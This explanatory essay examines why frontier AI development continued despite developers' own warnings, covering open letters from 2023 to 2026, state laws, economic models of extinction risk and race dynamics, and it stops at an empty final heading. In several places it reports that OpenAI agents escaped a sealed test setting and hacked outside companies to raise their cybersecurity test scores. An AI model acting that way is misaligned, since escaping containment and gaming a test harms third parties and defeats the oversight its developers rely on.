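# Why societies fail to halt technologies that their own developers warn about

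## The warnings, and what has been done about them

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the current case of a technology that keeps advancing although the people who build it say it could do enormous harm. Since 2023, the heads of leading AI companies, many of their employees and some of the scientists who founded the field have publicly warned that AI could cause mass unemployment or kill everyone. OpenAI (the maker of ChatGPT), Anthropic (the maker of Claude), Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI still compete to develop frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. By early December 2026, no government had ordered them to stop, so far as public reports show.

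How puzzling this is depends on what the warnings claimed and what they asked for. Several of them did not ask anyone to stop.

### Five warnings, 2023 to 2026

The first large public appeal came in March 2023, the month OpenAI released its model GPT-4. *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a US non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of AI, called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The pause was to be public and verifiable and to include every key actor, and governments were to impose a moratorium if the laboratories could not arrange one quickly. The letter raised both fears, asking whether people should "automate away all the jobs" and whether they should risk losing control of civilization. Yoshua Bengio, one of the scientists behind modern AI, signed it, as confirmed in *Yoshua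 Bengio joins hundreds of signatories in open letter*, published by Mila, the Quebec research institute he founded. By August 2026 the letter had 31,810 signatures. The Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) explained that the pause would not affect AI research in general or systems already on the market. No such pause took place in the six months after the letter.

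A second text followed in May 2023. The Center for AI Safety's one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk* said that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI" should be a global priority, alongside reducing the risks of pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories included Sam Altman, Dario Amodei and Demis Hassabis, who run OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, as well as Bengio, his fellow pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, and Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist. The organisers confirmed signatories by email or in person, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release*, so there is little doubt that these people meant to sign. DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023) noted that Yann LeCun, a prominent AI scientist then at Meta, had not signed. The statement proposes no measures, which probably made it easier for company heads to sign.

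In May 2025 Amodei told Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025) that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and push unemployment to between 10 and 20 percent within one to five years. He rejected the idea of stopping the technology: "You can't just step in front of the train and stop it." He wanted government to prepare people and to tax companies like his own. The data have given his forecast little support so far. Fortune (2026) reported in July that Peter McCrory, Anthropic's head of economics, had found no material rise in US unemployment due to AI. The forecast runs to 2030, so this finding does not refute it.

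The Future of Life Institute made a stronger demand in October 2025. Its *Statement on Superintelligence* calls for a prohibition on developing AI that exceeds human ability in nearly all intellectual work, which many of the leading companies name as their goal. The prohibition would last until there is broad scientific consensus that developers can proceed "safely and controllably", and "strong public buy-in". More than 700 people had signed when AFP's *Celebrities, AI giants urge end to superintelligence quest* (2025) reported the launch on 22 October. The signatories were unusually diverse. Hardin (2026), in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, lists Hinton and Bengio together with Steve Bannon, who served in Donald Trump's first administration, and Susan Rice, who was Barack Obama's national security adviser. Later totals are less certain.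 The institute's main site gave 134,015 signatures in August 2026, while an undated counter on the statement's own site shows 71,390.

The fifth warning came from employees of frontier AI companies, 1,171 of whom signed *Pacing the Frontier* in July 2026. The signatories included Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Meta AI's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao. They were worried about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more capable successors with less and less human work. They wrote that the leading companies believe they may be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities could then grow faster than anyone's ability to understand or control them. Every company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone, and the means to slow everyone down together do not exist. The signatories therefore asked the US government to support an international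 effort to develop them. The Decoder pointed out that the text does not call for a stop or a pause.

On 21 July, a week before that letter, OpenAI disclosed that agents built on its models had broken out of a sealed test setting, got onto the internet and hacked at least two outside companies, all to score higher on a cybersecurity test, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (Gold, 2026) reported that OpenAI and Anthropic then backed the letter's aim as companies, and that Altman said "we may have to pace the rate of AI development".

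Of these five warnings, only the two from the Future of Life Institute asked for a stop. For most of the period, the company heads described the danger and asked for preparation rather than a halt. Their position shifted in 2026, and by September Amodei (2026) was writing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that "we must slow the pace" at which models improve, which is still much less than stopping.

### What existed by early December 2026

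The companies had delayed some of their own work. Anthropic, for instance, put off the main training run of its next flagship model by at least six weeks while its smaller research projects continued (UA.News, *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence*, 2026). California, New York and Illinois had enacted frontier AI laws built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). Six technology chiefs signed a voluntary accord with President Trump in September, according to an Associated Press report carried by WPXI. The same report mentions a bill from Senator Bernie Sanders that would ban superintelligence permanently. Three less drastic bills would let a federal regulator block dangerous models, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), and Congress had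 passed none of them.

In September the legislators who led the drafting of three state AI laws wrote an open letter, which the New York State Assembly (2026) published. They called on the companies to work together, and described coordinated pacing as "likely the only" way to prevent a catastrophe. Two months earlier the companies' employees had asked the government to start building the means for coordination. Both groups had some power to act themselves, but each asked the other's institutions to do so.

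The nearest thing to a government halt lasted less than three weeks. On 12 June 2026 the US government sent Anthropic an export control directive, a type of order normally used to keep sensitive goods from foreign buyers. The order required the company to suspend foreign nationals' access to its two most advanced models, and Anthropic switched them off for all customers, according to Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*. The order covered foreigners living in the United States and, DW reported, Anthropic's own foreign employees. The Commerce Department lifted the controls at the end of the month. Fortune (2026) reported that Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary, said officials had worked with Anthropic to ensure that one of the models had "alignment" with US interests.

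The order restricted access to two finished models but did not forbid Anthropic to train new ones, so it did not halt frontier AI development. Still, the US government used existing powers to take two frontier models off the market at short notice, which weakens the easy explanation that there has been no halt because governments have no means to act in time. Its stated concern was national security, and an export control office is more used to dealing with foreign access to a powerful model than with a model that nobody can control.

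### Job losses and extinction are different kinds of harm

The 2023 letter and the 2025 statement mention unemployment and extinction close together. The two harms call for different responses, and an argument that holds for one often fails for the other.

Even a rapid rise in unemployment takes months or years, so statisticians can measure it, as McCrory did, and a government can still respond even if it starts late. Amodei forecasts job losses particularly among people starting office careers, while investors and AI companies would gain. A government could therefore, in principle, tax those who gain to compensate those who lose. Suppose, for illustration, that AI adds $2 trillion a year to a country's output and costs displaced workers $500 billion in wages. A tax of a quarter of the gain would replace the lost wages. Amodei suggested a small version in his Axios interview, a "token tax"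 of perhaps 3 percent of the revenue that companies earn each time someone uses a model.

It is uncertain whether anyone would pay such compensation. Amodei told Axios that democracy depends on ordinary people having leverage through the economic value they create, and that AI could take this leverage away. If he is right, the people who most need compensation would lose the power to demand it just as the need arose. Money also does not replace everything a job provides. Even so, a society that handles mass unemployment badly survives and can do better later.

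Extinction would leave nobody to compensate or to learn from the mistake. The wider term, existential harm, also covers any permanent and drastic loss of humanity's control over its future. People might survive such a loss, but by definition they could not reverse it. Trial and error, the usual way of making a new technology safe, therefore does not work for the worst harms. Evidence has to come from smaller events such as the escape of OpenAI's agents in July 2026, and a sceptic can always reply that the world survived those. Existential harm would also fall on everyone, including the developers, their investors and their families, so no separate group of victims has its own reason to organise.

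The natural remedies for unemployment are taxes, retraining and a slower spread of AI through workplaces, none of which requires halting AI development. Existential harm is a much stronger reason to halt it, because neither money nor later reform can repair such harm, but its probability is also much harder to establish.

### Bans, moratoria, pauses and slowdowns

A halt is any binding stop to developing or using a technology, or its abandonment by its developers. The strongest form is a permanent ban, such as the one in the Sanders bill. A moratorium is also binding but has a condition for ending it. The 2025 superintelligence statement therefore proposes a moratorium, although it calls it a "prohibition" and its conditions might take decades to meet.

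The statement's signatories have interpreted it differently. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, says in Hardin's press release that it is "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a demand for adequate safety measures. Another signatory described it in Asia Times as an unequivocal call for a global ban. The blogger thezvi argued in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now* that any reasonable version of such a ban would hardly affect AI development over the next few years, because it would apply only to work with a substantial chance of producing superintelligence directly. A person can therefore support the statement without wanting any company to change what it does this year, so a long list of names is weak evidence of demand for an immediate stop.

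A pause is a temporary stop to some or all development, and it may be voluntary or legal. The 2023 letter called for a pause, and Anthropic's six-week delay is a partial one. A company can also offer a conditional pause, promising to stop if all its main rivals verifiably stop too. In a slowdown, development continues at a slower pace. "Pacing", the word the companies came to prefer in 2026, can mean a slowdown now or only the ability to order one later. The July letter asked for that ability.

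It also matters which activity a rule stops. A ban on selling a model does not address the risks of training and testing it, and OpenAI's agents broke out during a test. A pause on very large training runs, like the one proposed in 2023, would let companies keep selling their existing models, which can already displace workers.

### What a halt requires

Societies have paused some technologies before, and the Future of Life Institute gave human cloning and human germline modification as examples. Several companies and at least two major powers are competing over frontier AI, so a lasting halt would need roughly the following.

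1. **The warning is believed.** People with the power to act have to take the danger as real. Amodei says that critics answer his forecasts with "You're just hyping it up".
2. **The benefits are judged not worth the risk.** Someone may accept the warning in full and still prefer to go on, for the sake of cured diseases or faster growth.
3. **Rivals stop too.** A company or country that stops alone may only hand the lead to a competitor, as the signatories of *Pacing the Frontier* stress.
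4. **Those who stand to lose organise.** Worry is common, and 64 percent of Americans told one poll that AI is developing "too fast", but worried people have to become a force that politicians fear or need.
5. **Lawmakers act.** They have to agree on a text and pass it while it still applies to the technology in front of them.
6. **Someone can check compliance.** Without verification, meaning a way for each party to confirm that the others are keeping their word, a promise to stop rewards whoever breaks it.

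Not every halt needs all six conditions. A company can drop a product without any law, and a town can refuse a data centre whatever China does. But a halt that must bind every frontier developer needs most of them at once. If each condition had an 80 percent chance of holding, independently of the others, all six would hold only about 26 percent of the time. The real conditions are surely not independent. Reliable verification would make it easier to believe that rivals will stop, and a serious accident could persuade the public and Congress at the same time. But one failure can also lead to another, since a government convinced that its rival will cheat has less reason to listen to the warning.

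## Whether carrying on is a reasoned choice

A halt requires, among other things, that people believe the warning and judge the benefits not worth the risk. Either condition can fail even when the political system is working, and that alone would explain why there was no halt.

### How large a risk could faster growth justify?

In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), the Stanford economist Charles Jones asked how large a chance of extinction people should accept in return for much faster growth. He imagines a single planner who chooses, on everyone's behalf, the number of years T to run advanced AI. Each year of running it raises consumption per person at rate g and carries a probability δ of killing everyone. After T years, consumption has grown from c₀ to c₀e^(gT), and the probability that humanity has survived is e^(−δT).

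The choice depends on how much people value being alive relative to being richer. Jones measures this as v(c), the value of a year of life divided by a year's consumption. In the United States, a year of life is worth around $250,000 on typical estimates and consumption per person is around $40,000, so v is about 6. One more year of AI raises consumption by a fraction g but brings a chance δ of losing life, which is worth v. The planner therefore keeps AI running as long as δ × v(c) is smaller than g, and stops when v(c) = g/δ.

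Suppose that AI makes consumption grow by 10 percent a year and that the risk is 1 percent a year. The planner then stops when v reaches 10. It starts at 6 and rises as people get richer, because another dollar matters less to them while their lives are worth more. How fast it rises depends on the utility function, which converts consumption into well-being:

u(c) = ū + c^(1−γ)/(1−γ), or ū + log c when γ = 1

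Jones sets the utility of being dead at zero and uses a constant, ū, to make the utility of being alive higher. The parameter γ measures how quickly additional consumption loses its value. With γ = 1, called log utility, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of well-being. Consumption then has to grow 55-fold before v reaches 10, so the planner runs AI for 40 years and accepts a one in three chance of extinction. With γ = 2, v reaches 10 when consumption has grown by 57 percent, which takes four and a half years, and the accepted risk is 4 percent. With γ = 3, the accepted risk is 2 percent.

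The answer varies so much because, when γ is above 1, utility can't exceed ū, however much people consume. With γ = 2 and Jones's other numbers, an average American today already has six-sevenths of the maximum utility. Unlimited wealth could add only the remaining seventh, while extinction would remove the six-sevenths they already have. Log utility has no upper limit, so a large enough gain in consumption can outweigh almost any risk short of certain death.

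The size of the risk matters just as much. If it is 2 percent a year instead of 1, g/δ is 5, below today's value of 6, and even the planner with log utility shuts AI down at once instead of using it for forty years. Jones writes that he made up both risk figures, and nobody can measure the risk precisely enough to tell them apart.

In a fuller version of the model, people face the risk once, when they start using AI, rather than every year. Without AI, consumption grows by 2 percent a year and people live 100 years on average. The table gives the highest risk of extinction at which Jones's planner would still go ahead.

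| How fast consumption loses value | 10% growth | 10% growth, lives twice as long | Unlimited consumption | Unlimited consumption, lives twice as long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| γ = 1.01 (almost log utility) | 35.0% | 57.2% | 93.4% | 95.1% |
| γ = 2 | 4.9% | 29.0% | 7.1% | 30.4% |
| γ = 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 26.9% |

With γ at 2 or 3, even unlimited consumption barely changes the maximum acceptable risk of extinction, but doubling the length of life raises it above 25 percent. Longer lives and a lower extinction risk both reduce the chance of dying, so the ceiling on the value of consumption does not limit the gain from living longer. Giving more weight to future generations makes the planner more careful if AI brings only wealth, and the acceptable risk falls towards zero as that weight grows. But if AI also halves the death rate, the acceptable risk can exceed 90 percent, because future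 generations would live longer too.

*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) uses a separate model in which the danger builds up as the economy grows, but its results also depend on whether additional consumption loses value faster than under log utility. If it does, the planner tolerates very little risk, however much AI speeds up growth; otherwise the planner tolerates far more.

So a well-informed person could choose to carry on. Someone who puts the risk of extinction at 10 percent and takes γ to be 2 should refuse if AI brings only growth, and accept if it doubles lifespans. But Jones compares using AI with never using it, while most of the warnings ask for something in between. He notes that it may be best to wait until further safety work can no longer lower the risk. *'The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk': An Extension for EAs* (2024), by Tom Houlden, adds the option of a pause.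 After he corrected an error in his code in 2025, some pause was optimal in certain cases. Jones's model also treats a 10 percent chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of 10 percent of the population. Many people would think it much worse, as Jones acknowledges, and would accept less risk.

### When slower is better

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) is instead about the speed of adoption. In its model, each sector of the economy can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to have very harmful uses. This event, called a disaster, could be mass unemployment, disinformation or a wave of cyberattacks. Some sectors that have switched then cannot switch back, and the damage is greater the more powerful the technology has become. Each year without a disaster makes one less likely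 ever to happen, so society learns by waiting. A sector should switch once its gain in output exceeds the expected loss from being stuck with the new technology if a disaster happens.

To illustrate, they assume a 20 percent chance that the technology is disastrous and an average wait of 20 years for the disaster if it is. Half of the sectors using the technology would be stuck with it, and the damage in each would be one to five times its output. The estimated chance that the technology is disastrous falls to about 8 percent after 20 years without a disaster, and to about 3 percent after 40. On the best path, full adoption takes about 40 years if the new technology grows at 2.6 percent a year and almost 60 if it grows at 3.8 percent. With these numbers, their formula implies that the first sector switches after about 18 years in the slow-growth case and 9 in the fast one, partly because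 they assume that the new technology starts out no better than the old.

Faster growth justifies slower adoption here because the damage also grows faster, and a few years' delay sacrifices little when the long-run gains are so large. The effect is strong in this example because the growth rate is close to the 4 percent discount rate, the rate at which future losses lose weight. A permanent yearly loss that grows at 2.6 percent has a present value of about 71 times its first year's amount, and one that grows at 3.8 percent has a present value of 500 times that amount. The model breaks down when growth reaches the discount rate, so it cannot handle the 10 percent growth that Jones considers. Where the possible damage is smaller than the output, the result reverses and faster growth justifies faster adoption.

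Acemoglu and Lensman's conclusion about firms is more robust. A firm counts only the damage it will bear itself, so it adopts the new technology too early, and the most dangerous sectors may even adopt it first. They mention AI disinformation, which could be a disaster for democracy and still make money for social media platforms. A tax set separately for each sector could fully correct this. Where such taxes are not feasible, barring the technology from the most dangerous sectors until it has proved reasonably safe would still be better than leaving firms alone, though it would generally not produce the best path of adoption.

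The model concerns the use of a technology and has little direct bearing on training ever more capable ones. It also assumes that society learns about the danger at the same speed whether or not anyone uses the technology, and a supporter of rapid release would object that people discover problems by using it. Even so, Acemoglu and Lensman's planner, who does not dislike risk as such, wants slower adoption than firms choose on their own. Someone weighing harms and benefits could therefore conclude that work on AI should continue, but more slowly than it does now.

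### Reasons to doubt the warnings

Someone who does not believe the warnings needs none of this arithmetic, and there are respectable reasons for disbelief, especially about jobs.

People have feared lasting technological unemployment since the Luddites, the English textile workers who broke machines in the 1810s, and the fear has so far been wrong for economies as a whole. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) attribute this to people's general abilities, which let them do something else when a machine took over their tasks. In *Thoughts on AI's Impact on the Labor Market, as of October 2026*, the labour-market analyst Guy Berger (2026) adds that predictions of rapid growth together with mass unemployment rarely explain what demand the extra output would meet. He is reasonably confident that AI will not cause lasting mass unemployment, though he expects disruption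 that will often be very unpleasant.

History is less reassuring for individual workers. Goldman Sachs found in US data going back to 1979 that workers displaced by technology had slower wage growth and a persistently higher risk of unemployment, according to NDTV Profit's *15 Million Jobs At Risk From AI*. The historical argument is also weakest for superintelligence, the technology the warnings are about. Displaced workers found new work because machines could not do most of what people do, and superintelligence would take away much of that advantage.

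Current data partly support both sides. Brynjolfsson and colleagues used payroll records covering 3.5 to 5 million US employees a month, up to June 2026, to compare occupations by how much of their work AI can do. They found no widespread job losses. Since the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, employment in their sample had grown by about 6 percent overall and by about 4 percent in the most exposed fifth of occupations. Among workers aged 22 to 25, however, employment fell by about 11 percent in the more exposed occupations and grew by about 10 percent in the less exposed ones. Employment of young workers in the more exposed occupations was therefore 19 percent lower than if it had kept pace with the less exposed ones, compared with 15 percent lower a year earlier. The decline came mostly from employers hiring fewer young people, not from dismissing more of them.

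Brynjolfsson and colleagues do not claim that AI caused the gap. The gap shrinks when they account for education, some of it began before ChatGPT, and it is larger in their payroll data than in national surveys. But it kept widening long after interest rates had peaked, and it is concentrated in jobs where people use AI to replace tasks rather than to help with them.

*Job Finding and Unemployment in the Age of AI* (Kaymak 2026), from the Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland, reports that unemployment has risen more in occupations exposed to AI since late 2022, because people there take longer to find work. *Aggregate or Structural* (Borovičková and Macaluso 2026), from the Richmond bank, traces about half of the national fall in job-finding since mid-2023 to workers with little exposure to AI, and calls AI an important but not dominant factor. *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown 2026) describes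 a study that found white-collar employment 1.5 million below its pre-pandemic trend. The researchers caution that higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom may explain part of that gap.

Other studies find no clear effect of AI on employment. Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, looked at the summer of 2026, when an effect on new graduates should have been easiest to see. Unemployment among new graduates did not jump compared with earlier summers, and it did not rise significantly relative to older graduates or young people without degrees. The result held when they included graduates who wanted a job but were not looking for one. Yale's Budget Lab found no connection in October between its measures of AI use and employment, according to EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear*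 (2026). A year earlier, its researchers reported in Brookings' *New data show no AI jobs apocalypse for now* that the mix of occupations was broadly stable 33 months after ChatGPT's release.

These findings are compatible because workers in their early twenties in exposed occupations are a small part of the labour force, so they can fare much worse without noticeably changing the national figures. Goldman Sachs estimates that AI takes about 25,000 jobs a month off US employment growth by replacing workers and adds back about 9,000 by helping them (IBTimes UK, *Goldman Sachs Warns AI Is Cutting Jobs Beyond Silicon Valley*, 2026). The bank also expects AI to displace about 15 million US workers eventually. At 25,000 a month that would take 50 years, so Amodei's forecast of 10 to 20 percent unemployment by 2030 requires an enormous acceleration. Current data support doubting his forecast, but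 they cannot rule out that acceleration because they describe what employers did with earlier, weaker models.

There are no such data for extinction, and experts disagree widely. Acemoglu and Lensman cite a 2022 survey of AI experts whose median estimate of existential risk was about 10 percent, while LeCun, who is as prominent as many of the signatories, did not sign the 2023 statement. But disagreement alone is a poor reason to carry on. Giving equal weight to an expert who says 10 percent and one who says zero produces an estimate of 5 percent, which is slightly above Jones's limit for γ = 2 when AI brings growth without longer lives. A person applying that limit would have to be fairly sure that the worried experts are wrong to dismiss their warning. The labour data don't justify that confidence, because a model could be dangerous in a laboratory long before it replaced many office workers.

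### The charge that the warnings are marketing

Critics often reply that the company heads issue warnings because doing so benefits their companies. Saying that a product might end the world implies that it is very powerful, which appeals to investors and customers. Warnings also invite regulation, and a large company can afford licences and audits that would keep a small competitor out of the market. Talk of a distant catastrophe may also draw attention away from present harms.

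The charge has some merit. The 2023 statement on extinction required almost no sacrifice from its corporate signatories. Amodei's proposed token tax would cost Anthropic money, but it would also cost its rivals money, and Anthropic has paid nothing because nobody has enacted it. A warning from someone with a product to sell can still be true, but the motive is a reason to give it less weight and look for better evidence.

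One kind of better evidence is a company accepting a loss that someone interested only in sales would not accept, such as the loss from delaying a model. Some companies delayed work in 2026, but a company loses little from a delay of weeks if every competitor is under the same pressure. Calling a product dangerous also risks a loss, because it gives officials a reason to restrict it. The order that took two of Anthropic's models off the market in June 2026 showed how expensive a restriction can be.

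Outside checks are more useful, and they exist for forecasts about jobs. The results have not supported the boldest of these, as the companies have partly conceded. Anthropic's head of economics found no material rise in unemployment due to AI, and Fairlie and Wu note that Altman had expected more displacement by now than has occurred. A company intent only on hype would have little reason to volunteer either statement. On extinction, outsiders can examine incidents such as the escape of OpenAI's agents in July 2026, but no incident of that size can show whether a far more capable system could be controlled.

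People with nothing to sell have also warned about AI. Jones lists published warnings about AI and existential risk from the computer scientist Bill Joy in 2000, the philosopher Nick Bostrom in 2002, the astronomer Martin Rees in 2003 and the judge Richard Posner in 2004, all before DeepMind or OpenAI existed. Academics may gain attention or grants from an alarming claim, but that is a much smaller interest than a stake in an AI company. The charge that warnings about AI are marketing therefore applies to some of the people who make them, but marketing cannot explain the warnings as a whole.

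People who reassure the public should face the same tests. Fairlie and Wu quote Jensen Huang, who runs Nvidia, which sells the chips AI runs on, calling talk of AI reducing jobs "complete nonsense". They also quote Marc Andreessen, who says that firms use AI as an excuse for job cuts and that until December 2025 it was not good enough to do those jobs. As a venture capitalist, Andreessen has his own reasons to want AI welcomed, and his claim about what AI could do covers only the period before then.

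Andreessen's suspicion of employers is still reasonable. Executives sound more modern when they blame layoffs on AI than when they admit to having hired too many people. Employers cited AI for 120,136 announced job cuts through September, according to NDTV Profit. Goldman Sachs attributes only 208,000 US corporate job cuts to AI since May 2023, according to People Matters' *Goldman Sachs links 208,000 job cuts to AI since 2023* (2026). The same article cites an OECD survey in which employers using AI were more than three times as likely to report adding staff as cutting it. Payroll records and household surveys deserve more trust than any of these parties' accounts. The payroll records show young workers in exposed occupations falling behind, but they don't establish that AI is the cause. The survey data that Fairlie and Wu used show no significant rise in graduate unemployment.

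Even where the charge is unfair, it helps prevent a halt. The leading experts on frontier models mostly work for the companies that sell them, so the best-informed warnings come from the people the public has most reason to distrust.

### Majorities and people who never agreed

Disbelief and a willingness to take risks explain part of the inaction, especially on unemployment, where waiting for better data is sensible. They do not explain why the 64 percent of Americans who find development "too fast" have not obtained a slower pace. These people believe at least part of the warning. They also have a respectable economic argument, since firms in Acemoglu and Lensman's model move faster than is best for the public.

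Jones's planner adds up everyone's well-being and decides for all of them, but he points out that people with different incomes would choose differently. With γ = 2 and a risk of 1 percent a year, his formula implies that a person who consumes half the US average would want AI to run for about eleven years and would accept a total risk of about 11 percent. A person who consumes twice the average would not want to run it at all. Extinction would kill both, so one of them would have to accept the other's choice, as would everyone in countries that have no frontier AI company and no say over the ones that exist.

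By the same reasoning, the heads of AI companies, who are very rich, should be among the most reluctant to gamble. Perhaps they expect much longer lives, or privately think the risk is smaller than they say. They may also never face the choice Jones describes, because his planner can shut down AI worldwide, while a company can shut down only its own.

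## Why developers who fear the technology keep building it

Whether it makes sense for one company to stop depends on what its rivals do, so two firms that both fear a catastrophe can each have good reason to carry on.

### Two firms that would both prefer to pause

The numbers in this example are invented. Two firms can each pause or race to build a very powerful AI. For either firm, leading alone is worth 100, sharing the lead 50, trailing 10 and a catastrophe 0. The chance of a catastrophe is 1 percent if both pause, 10 percent if only one races and 15 percent if both race. The table gives a firm's average result, which is the value of its position multiplied by the chance of avoiding a catastrophe.

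| The firm's choice | Rival pauses | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Pause | 49.5 | 9 |
| Race | 90 | 42.5 |

Racing gives a firm 90 instead of 49.5 if its rival pauses, and 42.5 instead of 9 if its rival races. Each firm therefore races whatever it expects the other to do, and each ends up with 42.5 when a joint pause would have given it 49.5. Game theorists call this collective-action problem a prisoner's dilemma. More pessimism about the odds doesn't easily solve it. Even if all three probabilities of catastrophe double, racing still gives 80 instead of 49 if the rival pauses, and 35 instead of 8 if the rival races, because each firm treats a catastrophe as only slightly worse than coming second.

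People who warn of extinction presumably think it is much worse than that. Suppose each firm loses a further D in a catastrophe. If the rival pauses, a firm that races gains 40.5 but raises the probability of catastrophe by 9 percentage points, so racing is worthwhile only if D is below 450. If the rival races, a firm that also races gains 33.5 but raises the probability by 5 percentage points, so racing is worthwhile only if D is below 670.

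When D is below 450, each firm does better by racing, whatever its rival does. A promise to pause therefore means little without a penalty for breaking it. Between 450 and 670, each firm does best by copying the other, so joint racing and joint pausing are both stable, and the outcome depends on trust. At D = 500, a firm should pause only if it is more than about 65 percent sure that its rival will, but at D = 600 the threshold falls to about 21 percent. In this middle range, a conditional pause could work without a penalty. Above 670, a firm does better by pausing even if its rival keeps racing.

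A stronger belief in the danger therefore changes the kind of problem the firms face. But 670 is less than seven times the value of winning the race, and someone who expects to die in the catastrophe could easily set D above 670. The example alone doesn't explain why company heads who signed the 2023 statement on extinction keep building.

Developers who fear AI may keep building it because they think their own company adds little to the danger. With many firms racing, one more might raise the probability of catastrophe by 1 percentage point instead of 5, and D would then have to exceed 3,550 before stopping alone became the better choice. Or they may think their company makes the race safer. If a careful firm believes that its presence lowers the probability from 10 to 8 percent, racing is the better choice however large D is. Two people can therefore fear the same catastrophe equally and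 still disagree about whether to build AI.

### How competition reduces safety

Real firms also choose how careful to be while they race. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models that choice as a competition between n teams to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a random capability c between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s wins, so precautions slow a team down. When μ is large, capability matters more than cutting corners.

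The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team gets 1 if its own AI works, 1 − e if a rival's AI works, and 0 in a disaster, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster.

Armstrong and colleagues look for the Nash equilibrium, the levels of safety at which no team can do better by changing its own level alone. Suppose no team knows any team's capability, including its own. If a team cuts its safety level s by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by about ε/μ, and winning instead of losing is worth s × e to it. But in the 1/n of cases where it would have won anyway, the cut adds ε to the probability of disaster. The gain and the loss balance at s = μ/(en), so the probability of disaster is 1 − μ/(en). If μ is at least en, every team takes full precautions.

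They also solve the model for teams that know only their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. The table applies their formulas to μ = 1, where a team can make up for the largest possible gap in capability by dropping all precautions.

| What each team knows | 2 teams, e = 1 | 5 teams, e = 1 | 2 teams, e = 0.5 | 5 teams, e = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 50% | 80% | 0% | 60% |
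| Only its own | 67% | 83% | 56% | 72% |
| Everyone's | 67% | 83% | 42% | 67% |

In the model, enmity between teams always raises the probability of disaster, and adding teams almost always does. The exception is when teams know only their own capability and capability matters much more than risk-taking in deciding who wins (a large μ). Only weak teams take risks in that case, and a weak team is unlikely to beat many others.

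More surprisingly, disaster is least likely in every column when teams don't know anyone's capability, including their own. A team that knows it is weak has a reason to gamble, and a strong team that knows a rival is close has to cut corners too. When everyone knows everyone's capability, the most capable team wins, and its level of safety is its lead over the next team divided by e. With e = 1, a lead of 0.2 gives a safety level of 0.2 and an 80 percent chance of disaster.

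Frontier AI companies probably come closest to this last case, because they can test each other's products and their leads are small. Amodei describes US frontier companies as "rarely more than a few months apart" (quoted in Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*).

The percentages are not forecasts, because teams in the model can't stay out of the race or make agreements, and only the winner's precautions affect the risk. But every team knows the risk exactly and loses everything in a disaster, so the model shows that teams can act recklessly even when they understand the danger and believe it is real. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that teams merge, share technology and build trust. Competition law limits how far companies can follow that advice.

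### The most optimistic developer decides

A harmful technology can also get built even if none of its developers are selfish. Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas (2013), in *The Unilateralist's Curse*, consider a group of people who all want what is best for everyone, but who each judge independently whether a project is a good idea. If any of them can carry it out alone, the most optimistic person's judgment determines whether it happens. For example, many people could have brought wild rabbits to Australia in 1859. Thomas Austin, a wealthy grazier, released some because he thought a few could do little harm, and their descendants destroyed large areas of farmland.

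In the mathematical version, N people each estimate a project's true value with a random error, and none is biased towards acting. If each has a probability p of wrongly thinking a harmful project good, the probability that at least one does is 1 − (1 − p)^N. If the project's true value is −1 and the errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, a single person gets it wrong 16 percent of the time. The chance that somebody goes ahead is about half among four people and 82 percent among ten.

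Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, recalls asking himself "whether to work in the field at all". He decided that the risk depends on how people build AI, and that he could help make that risk small. People who reached the opposite answer mostly don't lead AI laboratories, so even the most worried laboratory heads are likely to be more hopeful about their own influence than others who share their worry.

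The unilateralist's curse describes AI companies imperfectly, because they do not act for the common good alone and their judgements are not independent. They read the same research and hire from each other. *Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed* points out that people who know about the curse can largely avoid it by being more cautious. In an example calculated by Bostrom and colleagues, a person acting alone should go ahead if the estimated value is above zero, while each of four people should wait for an estimate above 1. The higher threshold is a demanding standard for someone who has to raise money for a project.

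Bostrom and colleagues also recommend that people in this situation defer to the group, such as by following laws that assign the decision to someone. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* replies that history does not clearly support such conformity, and Bostrom and colleagues concede this. The same mathematics applies to projects that one person can spoil. If a pause needs every developer's consent, the developer who least favors pausing can prevent it.

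### What the companies say about stopping

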